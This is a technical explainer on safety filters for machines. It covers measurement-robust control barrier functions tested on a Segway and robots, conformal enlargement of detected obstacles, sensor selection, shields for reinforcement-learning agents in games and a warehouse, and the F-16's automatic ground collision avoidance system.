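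In the same example, the tube was 31.7% larger than the set of a backup filter. However, the backup filter's set matches the tube's size if the filter simulates its manoeuvre for 83% longer, and by the paper's formula it would approach 94% of the largest set with even longer simulations. The tube's advantage is that checking it takes one short calculation, whereas the backup filter has to run a simulation at every step.

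The objection about models is harder to answer. An ordinary filter has to predict how the car will respond, at the edge of grip, to any command from the fast controller. Recoverability needs a reliable model of only the recovery mode. But that mode also has to take over a car that is close to sliding, so the model still has to cover how wet tyres behave at the edge of the tube.

The single switch would be a drawback for ordinary cruise control. Once the recovery mode takes over, it stays in charge, and Berrueta and colleagues leave the further proof needed to return to normal driving to later work. A racing team may accept that because nothing interferes with the driver or controller until the last safe moment. But a commuter's car closes in on slower traffic many times an hour, and each time a filter with γ = 0.5 only has to brake at about 1 m/s² for a few seconds.

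## A Segway with a camera: paying for perception error in the detector or the controller

The cruise control filter calculates its acceleration limit from a measured gap. When the measured gap is 60 m and γ = 0.5 per second, the filter lets the car accelerate at up to 1.4 m/s². If the true gap is only 55 m, the car should not accelerate at all, but the filter still allows it to because it has applied a correct calculation to a wrong distance.

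An engineer can leave room for such errors in the controller, enlarge the obstacles that the detector reports, or buy better sensors.

### Adding the error bound to the barrier condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, put the margin in the controller. They assume a known bound ε on the distance between the true state x and the estimated state x̂. Let the rate of change of h be F(x) + G(x)·u, where F is the rate without any command and G is the effect of the command u. (For the car, F is v_L − v and G is −1.8.) The ordinary barrier condition requires F(x) + G(x)·u + α(h(x)) to be at least zero. The filter knows only x̂, so Dean and colleagues require more than zero there:

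F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_F + L_α + L_G‖u‖).

Here ‖u‖ is the size of the command, and the three L's are Lipschitz constants, each the fastest rate at which its function can change as the state changes. If the estimate is off by at most ε, then F is off by at most ε·L_F, and the same goes for α(h) and G. The right-hand side adds up the three worst cases, so a command that passes the test at x̂ also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state. If such a command always exists, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function.

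Suppose only the gap to the car in front is uncertain, by up to 5 m. F and G do not depend on the gap, and γh changes by γ per metre, so the right-hand side is 5γ. This has the same effect as subtracting 5 m from the measured gap. When the measured gap is 60 m, the acceleration limit falls from 1.4 m/s² to zero, which is the correct limit for a true gap of 55 m.

The general formula can be much more cautious because it uses a single ε for errors in the whole state, combining metres and metres per second. If the engineer sets ε = 5 for the gap and both speeds together, the filter also allows for speed errors of 5 m/s, and the car has to brake at 5.4 m/s². Bounding each error separately avoids this.

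The term with ‖u‖ turns the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program. When a command has several parts, such as two wheel torques, its size ‖u‖ is the square root of a sum of squares, so the limit is no longer linear in u. The limit now keeps a multiple of ‖u‖ below a linear function of u, which describes a cone. The problem is still convex, so standard software can solve it many times a second.

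The same term can leave the filter without any permitted command. Suppose one unit of command raises h at a rate of 2 at the estimated state, and this effect can change by 5 per metre of position error. With ε = 0.2 m, the guaranteed effect is only 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the filter needs at least twice the command. With ε = 0.4 m, the guaranteed effect is zero, so a stronger command does not help, and the condition holds only if the machine is safe enough without a command. This calculation assumes unlimited motors, and a real machine runs out of permitted commands at a smaller ε.

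In practice, engineers add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition at a heavy penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but it doesn't guarantee safety when it uses the slack.

Dean and colleagues also turn the largest tolerable ε into a requirement for the detector. If the error stays below half of that value at every state in the safe set, a permitted command always exists. The factor of one half accounts for the filter's state estimate, which may itself be off by ε. Because the tolerable error varies from state to state, engineers should collect the most training images where it is smallest. In the paper's simplified error model, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples, so halving that part takes four times as many images.

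### Testing the robust filter on a Segway

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances itself. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt. With the error bound ε set to 0.2, the robust filter kept the tilt and its rate of change within limits, while an ordinary filter did not. The Segway stayed safe in the robust run even though the largest estimation error, 0.201, slightly exceeded the bound.

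In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues moved the test to a real Segway. A Segway is hard to stop because its wheels must first roll forward under the body to make it lean back. The researchers therefore built the safe set from a backup manoeuvre in which a balancing controller takes over for one second.

The Segway drove forward at 1 m/s and had to stay within 2 m of its starting point. A stereo camera on board estimated its position. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor measured speed and tilt so accurately that Cosner and colleagues added no margin for error in those readings. They compared the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system and set ε to 0.4 m, a fifth of the permitted distance. The filter ran 250 times a second.

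With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both stayed inside. In a simulation with a constant error of 0.4 m, the Segway with the ordinary filter crossed the limit after 3 seconds.

This demonstration gives no failure rate. The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constants. Cosner and colleagues estimated some of them by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest change, so the true constants may be larger.

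### What one worst-case bound costs

Van Dolderen's master's thesis at Delft, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (2025), measures what a robot loses when ε has to cover the place where its position estimates are poorest. In the simulation, a square robot, 1 m on each side, had to pass through six openings between 1.75 m and 2.50 m wide. The filter reserves room for the robot's diagonal, 1.41 m. Beacons give good position estimates in some places and poor ones in others, and an error bound of 0.3 m covers the poorest.

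The thesis compares three filters with the same planner. The baseline uses one ε and one set of Lipschitz constants everywhere. Another version adjusts ε to the quality of the position estimate at the robot's location. The full method, CALM-CBF, also uses Lipschitz constants for just the area the robot can reach in its next two control steps. If the robot stops making progress near an obstacle, a supervisor program reduces the margin and lowers the speed limit.

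| Filter | Extra clearance, openings | Extra clearance, cluttered field | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worst-case ε | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | no |
| Local ε | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | no |
| CALM-CBF | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | yes |

Extra clearance is the free width the filter needed beyond the robot's diagonal. Enlarging the obstacles on both sides by 0.3 m accounts for only 0.6 m of the baseline's extra clearance, so the other 0.37 m probably came from Lipschitz constants that fit the worst part of the whole area. CALM-CBF may need less than 0.34 m, because the narrowest opening still left that much. No robot collided, but each filter had only three runs in each setting.

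Most of the improvement came from the local ε, but the robot reached its goal only with the full method, which weakens the safety guarantee. To reduce the margin, the supervisor discards the steepest changes found in sampling and uses a lower percentile, such as the 90th. Van Dolderen proves worst-case safety only at the 100th percentile. In runs that varied the supervisor's settings, the average percentile was between 85.5 and 94.8, so the robot drove at least part of the way without that guarantee.

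The local ε isn't a strict bound either. It covers three standard deviations, or 99.7% of Gaussian errors along one axis. At 50 independent estimates a second, about one estimate every seven seconds would fall outside it. A single miss does not mean a collision, but the filter's proof assumes there are none.

### A larger margin for unfamiliar images

A local ε helps only if the perception software can detect when its estimate is poor. A neural network can be badly wrong about images unlike its training data, and a bound measured on familiar images does not apply to them. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) multiplies the margin by a score of how unfamiliar the current measurement is.

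Before the robot drives, they run the network on familiar data with known true states. They discard examples whose scores lie far from the average and find the largest ratio of error to score among the rest. During the drive, the filter multiplies this ratio by the current score and uses the result as ε in Dean and colleagues' condition.

They tried two scores. The first is how much the networks in an ensemble, each trained separately, disagree in their answers. The second, SCOD, needs only one network and compares that network's sensitivity to the new measurement with its sensitivity to the training data.

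In simulation, a small race car with a laser scanner had to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The network's training data contained only circles with a radius of at most 0.5 m. The unfamiliar obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each row covers 1,000 runs:

| Filter | Obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | familiar | 100% | 0% | 0% |
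| Ordinary | unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble made the margin so large that the car got stuck in two thirds of the runs. SCOD gave a much smaller margin, but its error range contained the true distance in only 21% of cases and the true direction in 54%. The range therefore did not bound the error, and the proof behind the robust filter does not cover these runs. The absence of collisions is good evidence of safety for this car and these obstacles, but little evidence about others.

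The rule for discarding examples also strongly affects the results. Yun and Azizan kept only examples with scores within one standard deviation of the average. When they widened the range to five standard deviations, a few examples with very low scores raised the ratio, and the share of cars using SCOD that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

Another simulation used a four-legged robot with a camera and a controller that steered it into an obstacle. With the ordinary filter, the robot collided in 2% of trials in clear conditions and in 97% of trials with a different obstacle in dense fog. Neither version of ATOM-CBF collided in fog. But the robot had no goal to reach, so one that stood still would have scored just as well. Neither experiment included a robust filter with a fixed ε, so it is unclear how much better the adaptive margin is than a constant one.

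### Enlarging the detected obstacles

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) put the margin in perception instead. They enlarge every box that the detector draws around an obstacle, then pass the boxes to an ordinary planner. They choose how much to enlarge the boxes with conformal prediction, which uses a set of past errors to bound the next one.

Suppose an engineer has N past error scores and wants the next score to exceed the bound with a probability of at most p. The bound is the k-th smallest past score, where

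k = (N + 1)(1 − p), rounded up.

With 400 scores and p = 15%, k is 341. The method works because the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, provided it comes from the same source as the others. The errors don't have to follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution.

Dixit and colleagues calibrate the detector in five steps:

1. Collect rooms like those where the robot will work, with the true positions of all obstacles.
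2. Run the detector from many robot positions in each room.
3. For each room, find the smallest distance by which the boxes must grow on every side to cover all obstacles from all of those positions. This distance is the room's score.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest.
5. Enlarge every box by this distance when the robot is working.

The simple formula for k holds on average over all the sets of rooms the engineer might have collected. Dixit and colleagues want 99% confidence in the one set they have, so they use a slightly larger k, about 357 in the 400-room example.

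They use the worst position in each room because enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route. The robot then sees the obstacles from other angles, where the detector may do worse. A version that averages over positions doesn't protect against this, and it enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 m, compared with 0.73 m for the worst-position version.

The robot needs the full 0.73 m only at first, because it marks as occupied just the area where all its enlarged boxes so far overlap. If each box covers the real obstacle, so does the overlap, which shrinks as the robot sees the obstacle from more angles.

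In hardware tests, a four-legged robot crossed an 8 m by 8 m room with four to eight chairs in 30 different layouts. The target was safety in at least 85% of rooms. With the 0.73 m enlargement, the robot was safe in 90% of the trials. With a 0.02 m enlargement, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. In the successful trials, the two versions took paths of similar length. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the target, because 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. In 100 simulated rooms, the method had no collisions but reached the goal slightly less often than the alternatives.

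The guarantee covers a whole room rather than a single image. In at least 85% of new rooms, the enlarged boxes cover every obstacle from every position tested, so a planner that is safe with a correct map is safe there too. The guarantee holds only if the new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, the obstacles stand still, the robot knows its own position, and the planner accounts for how the robot moves. The hardware test only loosely met the first condition because the calibration rooms were simulated, and the guarantee would not apply in Yun and Azizan's fog.

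### Buying better sensors

A better sensor reduces the error itself. Van Dolderen ran CALM-CBF through the openings once at each of three noise levels. At a maximum standard deviation of 0.20 m, the filter required 0.65 m of extra clearance and the robot got stuck. It also got stuck at 0.15 m. At 0.10 m, the filter required 0.34 m of extra clearance and the robot reached its goal.

Sensors add expense, weight, power use and computation, so the engineer has to decide what the machine needs to see. *CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) derives this from what the planner needs. One example is whether a car that drives at most 30 km/h in a city must detect a pedestrian at 1 km, 50 m or 10 m. With a response time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s², the car stops within about 15 m. For a pedestrian who stands still, 10 m would be too short and 1 km far more than the planner can use.

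CODEI runs the planner in simulation and records every place where the planner checks for an obstacle. The sensors must cover these occupancy queries. CODEI uses real data to estimate how often each combination of sensor and detection software misses an object (the false-negative rate) and how often it reports one that isn't there (the false-positive rate). Both rates depend on conditions such as distance and light. A place counts as covered if both are below a chosen threshold.

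An integer linear program, an optimisation with yes-or-no choices, then selects the sensors, software and mounting positions that cover the whole list with the least cost, weight or power. It is part of a larger optimisation that also chooses the vehicle body, the planner and the computer.

In the case study, Milojevic and colleagues designed an autonomous car for city driving. More complex driving tasks needed more resources, and the required performance affected which software the method selected. Cameras were preferable when price and weight mattered most, and lidar (laser scanners) when energy and computing time did.

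A sensor design can be too cautious as well. If the designers know little about how other road users move, they have to assume that objects may come from any direction at any speed. The planner then checks more places, and the car needs more sensors. The error thresholds also matter, because too many false positives make the car brake for nothing and too many false negatives mean it may not brake when it should.

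CODEI treats detection as a yes-or-no question, so its error rates do not measure how far a detected pedestrian may be from the estimated position. Dean and colleagues' ε covers that error but not a missed pedestrian, for whom there is no estimated position. The calibrated boxes cover a missed obstacle only if a neighbouring box is enlarged enough to include it. Someone who buys better sensors therefore still needs a margin for position error, though perhaps a smaller one.

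### Two margins for the same error

For an error in an obstacle's position, the enlarged detector and the robust controller can have the same effect. Suppose a robot approaches a wall and controls its speed directly. The ordinary filter limits its speed to γd, where d is the distance to the wall. The robust condition lowers the limit to γ(d̂ − ε), where d̂ is the estimated distance. If the detector instead moves the wall closer by ε, the ordinary filter produces the same limit. If the system uses both, the limit is γ(d̂ − 2ε), and the robot stays at least ε farther from the wall than it needs to.

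In van Dolderen's openings, the robot's diagonal leaves between 0.17 m and 0.54 m free on each side. Suppose the obstacles may be up to 0.25 m from where the detector places them. With one margin of 0.25 m, the robot fits through four of the six openings. With both margins, it needs 0.50 m on each side and fits through only one. The second margin rules out three safe openings without making the robot safer, as long as the 0.25 m bound holds. With the 0.73 m boxes, the gap between two detected chairs would have to be 2.92 m wider than the robot with both margins, instead of 1.46 m wider with one.

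The duplicate margin helps if the calibrated one fails, as it may in up to 15% of rooms. But an engineer who wants that protection can calibrate the detector for 95% of rooms instead of 85%. This also enlarges the boxes, but the engineer knows how much protection the extra distance adds. Nobody has calculated how much the accidental second margin adds, and none of these studies tests the two margins together.

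The detector seems the better place for a margin against errors in obstacle positions, because the planner and the filter then use the same map. Van Dolderen's baseline robot got stuck because its planner chose a path through an opening that its filter kept it from entering. The controller is the better place for a margin against errors in speed or tilt, which change how the machine responds to a command. If the robot's own position is also uncertain, it may need a margin for that on top of the enlarged boxes. Errors in the robot's position and in the obstacles' positions may also be correlated, as in Baral's simulation.

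An engineer who uses both methods should therefore leave the obstacle error out of the controller's ε. In the Segway test, this would have made the robust controller unnecessary, because the camera's 0.4 m error affected only the position. An ordinary filter with the limit moved from 2 m to 1.6 m should have been enough.

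## Learning agents under a shield: which actions to forbid

Shields are safety filters that forbid actions instead of adjusting them. Most of the work on them concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent receives a reward or a penalty after each action and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most. Because it has to try actions to find out what they do, it will also try dangerous ones unless something stops it.

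### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues explain their method with the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The agent operates the valve and tries to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

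The construction has four steps:

1. Write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. G stands for "always" and X for "one step later", here one second. The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100). The rule for a closing valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds.
2. Describe the environment in an abstract model that contains only what matters for the rule. The tank's model includes the water level and the possible flows but not the heater.
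3. Combine the rule and the model into a game. In each turn, the environment picks any behaviour that the model allows, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. Work backwards from the losing states. Mark them first, then mark every state where each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark. The unmarked states are the winning region.

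The shield permits an action if, under the model, it is certain to lead to another state in the winning region. The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with no outflow, would add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

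Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if that action would lead to breaking the rule in some environment that fits the model. Any needless caution therefore comes from the model, which covers other environments besides the real tank. For example, if the tank's pump never delivers more than 1.2 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 96 litres, but the shield would still forbid it.

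A model that is too narrow does more harm. If the engineer enters an inflow of 1.2 litres per second but the pump delivers 2, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 96 litres and the tank overflows. Under this construction, the game also counts as won once the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield permits every action from then on.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

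A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose an action first and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with an already trained agent, without retraining it or giving it information about the shield.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action that the agent proposes during training, the designers can penalise that action or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one.

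Alshiekh and colleagues tried both kinds of shield in simulation. An unshielded car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. With the water tank, shielded agents found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones, though both found it. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same.

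A robot in a grid of 15 by 9 cells had to visit two regions while another robot circled between them. The only shielded agent that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it. Agents that named a single action or were penalized for corrections found a worse path. The penalty seems to guard against a danger the shield already covered. Because the shield prevented the crash, the penalty could only teach the agent to avoid places where corrections happen, even if the best path runs through them.

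### Permitting small risks

A shield of this kind forbids an action that could lead to failure even if the chance is one in a million. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, use a model that includes probabilities, called a Markov decision process. For each action, a program computes the risk of a later failure, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if

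δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action).

The threshold δ ranges from 0 to 1. At δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest action, and at δ = 0 it may take any. Because the rule compares actions with each other, it always allows at least one, whereas a fixed limit on risk could forbid every action in a dangerous state.

Suppose three actions carry a 1%, 5% and 20% risk of the agent becoming unsafe. With δ = 0.9, the highest permitted risk is 1%/0.9, or about 1.1%, so the shield allows only the first action. It would allow the second if δ were 0.2 or less, and the third if δ were 0.05 or less.

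An engineer could instead permit an action if its probability of staying safe is at least δ times that of the safest action. With δ = 0.9 the cut-off is 0.891, which permits two actions, and with δ = 0.97 it is 0.960, which permits only one. δ = 0.9 therefore gives a different shield depending on which probabilities are compared, so a reader who sees only the value of δ cannot tell how strict the shield is.

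Comparing risks also has the odd effect of making the shield strictest where the agent has a perfectly safe action and most lenient where every action is risky. If one action carries no risk, the shield forbids every action that carries any, for any δ above zero. If the safest action has a 30% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits actions with risks of up to 60%.

### Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. A dot earns 10 points and each step costs 1. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, and getting caught costs 500. The researchers estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. They left the dots out of the safety model, which reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² in one maze. The shield looked ten steps ahead, and it temporarily lowered δ whenever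 the agent stopped making progress. The results are averages over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

These scores mostly measure survival. In the smallest maze, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. Since a win is worth 1,000 points more than getting caught, that accounts for 800 of the 895 points gained. In the largest maze, both agents almost always got caught, but the shielded one collected about 840 points first, compared with about 370 for the other. Jansen and colleagues did not compare different values of δ, so the test does not show how a stricter or looser threshold would have affected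 the scores.

They did vary the amount of shielding in a simulated warehouse, where a forklift truck had to fetch packages without hitting other trucks. The most dangerous area was around the exit, so they shielded only the crossings closest to it:

| Crossings shielded | Score | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −28 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference. The agent could therefore do without a shield in most of the warehouse, which saved computing time. Here too, about nine tenths of the gain in score came from avoiding collisions and completing the job, so the table cannot show whether the shield also made the truck take detours.

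### Why a shield forbids safe actions

The commonest cause is probably a coarse model. Take a robot on a floor of 4 m by 4 m with a hole in it. The robot moves 1 m at a time, up, down, left or right:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | |
| B | | hole | | |
| C | | | | |
| D | | | | |

The robot can make 44 moves from the 15 floor cells without leaving the grid. A shield with this model forbids the four that end in the hole and permits the other 40.

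Now suppose the model divides the floor into four blocks of 2 m by 2 m and records only which block the robot is in. The top left block contains the hole, so the whole block counts as unsafe and the robot loses three good cells. In the top right block, any move to the left might enter the unsafe block, so the shield forbids moving left from all four cells, even though a robot in column 4 would only get to column 3. For the same reason, it forbids moving up anywhere in the bottom left block. The robot keeps 12 cells and 28 moves. Only two of the eight moves the shield forbids in those cells lead into the hole.

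A poor position sensor has the same effect as a coarse model. If the robot cannot tell B3 from B4, the shield has to forbid moving left in both.

Assuming a worst-case opponent also makes a shield more cautious. Suppose the robot slides one cell too far in one move out of a thousand. The two-player game has no probabilities, so the shield must treat the slide as possible on every move. Even with the 1 m cells, it then also forbids moving left from B4 and up from D2, which leaves 38 moves. A fixed limit of 1% risk per move would permit both moves, but Jansen and colleagues' rule would forbid them because the robot always has a move without risk.

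Assuming a worst-case opponent can still be worthwhile. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small grid game in which an agent has to reach a goal before an adversary catches it. The paper reports that the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary, and its reward stayed low throughout training. With a shield computed against a worst-case adversary, the agent could concentrate on reaching the goal.

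Looking further ahead makes a shield more cautious if it has a fixed limit on risk. An unavoidable risk of 0.1% per step adds up to about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand. A shield with a 5% limit would therefore permit actions if it looked ten steps ahead, but none if it looked a thousand steps ahead. Errors in the model also build up over time, another reason Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead. But a short look-ahead misses dangers that develop slowly. With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from getting surrounded.

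### A limit on the total risk

None of this limits the agent's total risk, because a shield that judges each action separately can let small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. In each of the first two, the agent can choose an action with no added risk or one with a 10% chance of immediate failure. One risky choice brings the total risk to 19%, and two bring it to 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, the agent may make one risky choice but not both. Jansen and colleagues' shield with δ = 0.5 permits both, because each choice, judged separately, gives a total risk of 19% against a minimum of 10%.

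Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always keep the total risk within such a limit and also permit every policy that stays within it. Suppose a robot ends up in the left or the right corridor with equal probability, each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit is a 50% chance of crashing. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts is within the limit, but a policy that takes both always crashes. When the robot tries to take the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right corridor. The shield must therefore either block a shortcut, which forbids a policy within the limit, or allow both, which permits the policy that always crashes.

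Designers therefore have to decide what to assume about the corridor the robot did not enter. A pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst, keeps the total risk within the limit, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no risk. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and cannot guarantee that risk stays within the limit.

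Their third design starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the choices that the agent tried to make, as long as the total risk stays within the limit even if the agent uses every permission it has. Heck and colleagues found this shield much more permissive than the other safe ones. However, it needs a lot of recorded behaviour, and if it allows a useless risky choice early, adding a useful one later may exceed the limit.

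The shield also has to wait until the end of a run before it permits any new actions. If it updated immediately, it would permit the left shortcut in a run that went left and the right shortcut in a run that went right, and the robot would crash every time.

### Shielding in training, in use, or both

An agent that learns on a real machine needs a shield from the start. In a simulator, where a crash does no damage, the case for a shield depends on how it affects learning. Most of the evidence is favourable. Shielded agents learned faster in most of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, and in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* a shielded agent crossing slippery ground beside lava reached a high reward early in training. But Jansen and colleagues warn that a shield can restrict exploration and leave the agent with a worse policy. They suggest that accepting small risks early may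 help the agent explore and reduce its risk in the long run.

An agent that trains under a shield can come to depend on it. Suppose the water-tank agent keeps choosing to open the valve at 95 litres. The shield keeps the valve closed, and the agent gets the reward for a closed valve. It never learns that its choice was dangerous, and the tank may overflow once the shield is removed. Penalties for corrected actions make such choices rarer, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy can still include unsafe actions. With or without penalties, a correcting shield has to stay on after training.

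An agent's good score does not justify removing its shield. The unshielded agent beside the lava ended up with a reasonable reward but still kept slipping into the lava.

Adding a shield only after training has a different drawback. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the shield's corrections can force the machine into safe but poor behaviour. A shield that intervenes only when the agent is about to do something unsafe can also make the machine oscillate at the edge of the safe region, as the agent repeatedly steers toward the edge and the shield moves it back. An agent trained with the shield has had the chance to find a route that needs few corrections.

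The best default therefore seems to be to use the same shield in training and in use, with no extra penalty for corrections. The shield also should not change during training. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning method guaranteed to settle on a policy without a shield will also settle on one with a shield, but their argument assumes that the shield always responds in the same way. Heck and colleagues' third design changes after every run, so an engineer who wants its extra freedom may have to freeze the shield and let the agent finish learning under that final version.

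## Fighter jets that pull up by themselves: intervening as late as possible

The American F-16 fighter has a safety filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that can take the controls from the pilot. The pilot can switch it off, so its designers had to make it act late enough that pilots would leave it on. It prevents crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot is disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious. (A fighter pilot can pass out in a hard turn, when blood drains from the head.) From 2000 to 2013, the US military lost 23 pilots and 29 aircraft, across three types of fighter, in crashes that such a system could have prevented, according to Suplisson's 2015 Air Force dissertation, *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*.

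### How the system takes over

The F-16 system works in six steps:

1. Satellite navigation and motion sensors supply the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. The software reads terrain heights from a stored map, in a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft. It divides the area into distance bands and keeps only the highest point in each.
3. Twelve times a second, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
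4. If that path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer, the autopilot takes over.
5. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g. If the aircraft is banked more than 90 degrees, the autopilot waits for the roll to pass 90 degrees before it pulls, because pulling while inverted would steer the aircraft toward the ground.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot gets control back.

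Like the backup filters in the cruise control section, the software keeps checking whether an escape manoeuvre would still work. But it leaves the pilot's commands alone until it is almost too late for the manoeuvre to work.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

Suplisson lists three design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

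The first requirement means the autopilot must not fly a healthy aircraft into a hillside because of bad data. If the navigation data degrade too far, the system goes into standby, even though this leaves the pilot unprotected.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source software of this kind, explains that the second requirement outranks the third because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering. Needless pull-ups could also distract or disorient a pilot. Suppose one design can prevent 98% of these crashes but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off on half their flights. It would prevent about 49% of the crashes, far fewer than a design that can prevent only 80% but always stays on.

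Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Warnings have to come early enough for the pilot to hear, understand and react to them, so they often reach pilots who were already about to pull up. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) called excessive nuisance warnings the main limitation of such systems, because pilots soon learned to ignore them. Suplisson reports that Navy pilots commonly disabled an early version before takeoff. A 2006 Pentagon analysis found no statistically significant change in the rate of these fighter crashes over 40 years, despite better training and warning systems.

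Other evidence is more favourable to warnings, although they can't help an unconscious pilot. A later Navy system warns the pilot only when two different recovery paths are both about to hit the ground, which reduces nuisance warnings. The Naval Safety Center found that the system significantly reduced crashes into the ground among F/A-18s. Among large US commercial aircraft, these crashes fell from about nine a year to four after warning systems became mandatory.

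### How late is late enough

In 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew an F-16 toward the ground and manually triggered an automatic recovery at the height where they felt comfortable. They went lower on each run for as long as they were willing, and rated their anxiety after each recovery. The ratings showed whether they had triggered it earlier or later than they meant to.

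The engineers then calculated how many seconds were left on each run before the recovery would no longer clear the ground. If the system took over with more than 1.5 seconds left, an F-16 pilot could regard it as a nuisance.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the interval between this line and the last possible recovery the nuisance budget. Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly because the height needed depends on how steeply the aircraft is diving. Take an F-16 flying at 460 knots over flat ground, and ignore the time it needs to roll and to build up to 5 g:

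| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 s before it | Earliest acceptable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 70 ft | 200 ft | 270 ft |
| 60 degrees | 2,200 ft | 1,000 ft | 3,200 ft |

A fixed trigger at 3,200 feet would interrupt every low-level flight, and one at 270 feet would be far too late in a steep dive.

The nuisance budget also has to cover errors in navigation, terrain data and the predicted path. In the shallow dive, the aircraft descends only 200 feet in 1.5 seconds. A map that is 200 feet too high therefore triggers the pull-up 1.5 seconds early, and one that is 200 feet too low uses up the whole budget before the system acts. Suplisson notes that an older terrain database contained vertical errors of hundreds of feet, and in places more than a thousand. The F-16 uses heights that a Space Shuttle radar measured in February 2000, using one method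 for most of the world's land. The radar also picked up buildings and at least part of the height of forests, which helps because an aircraft can hit those too.

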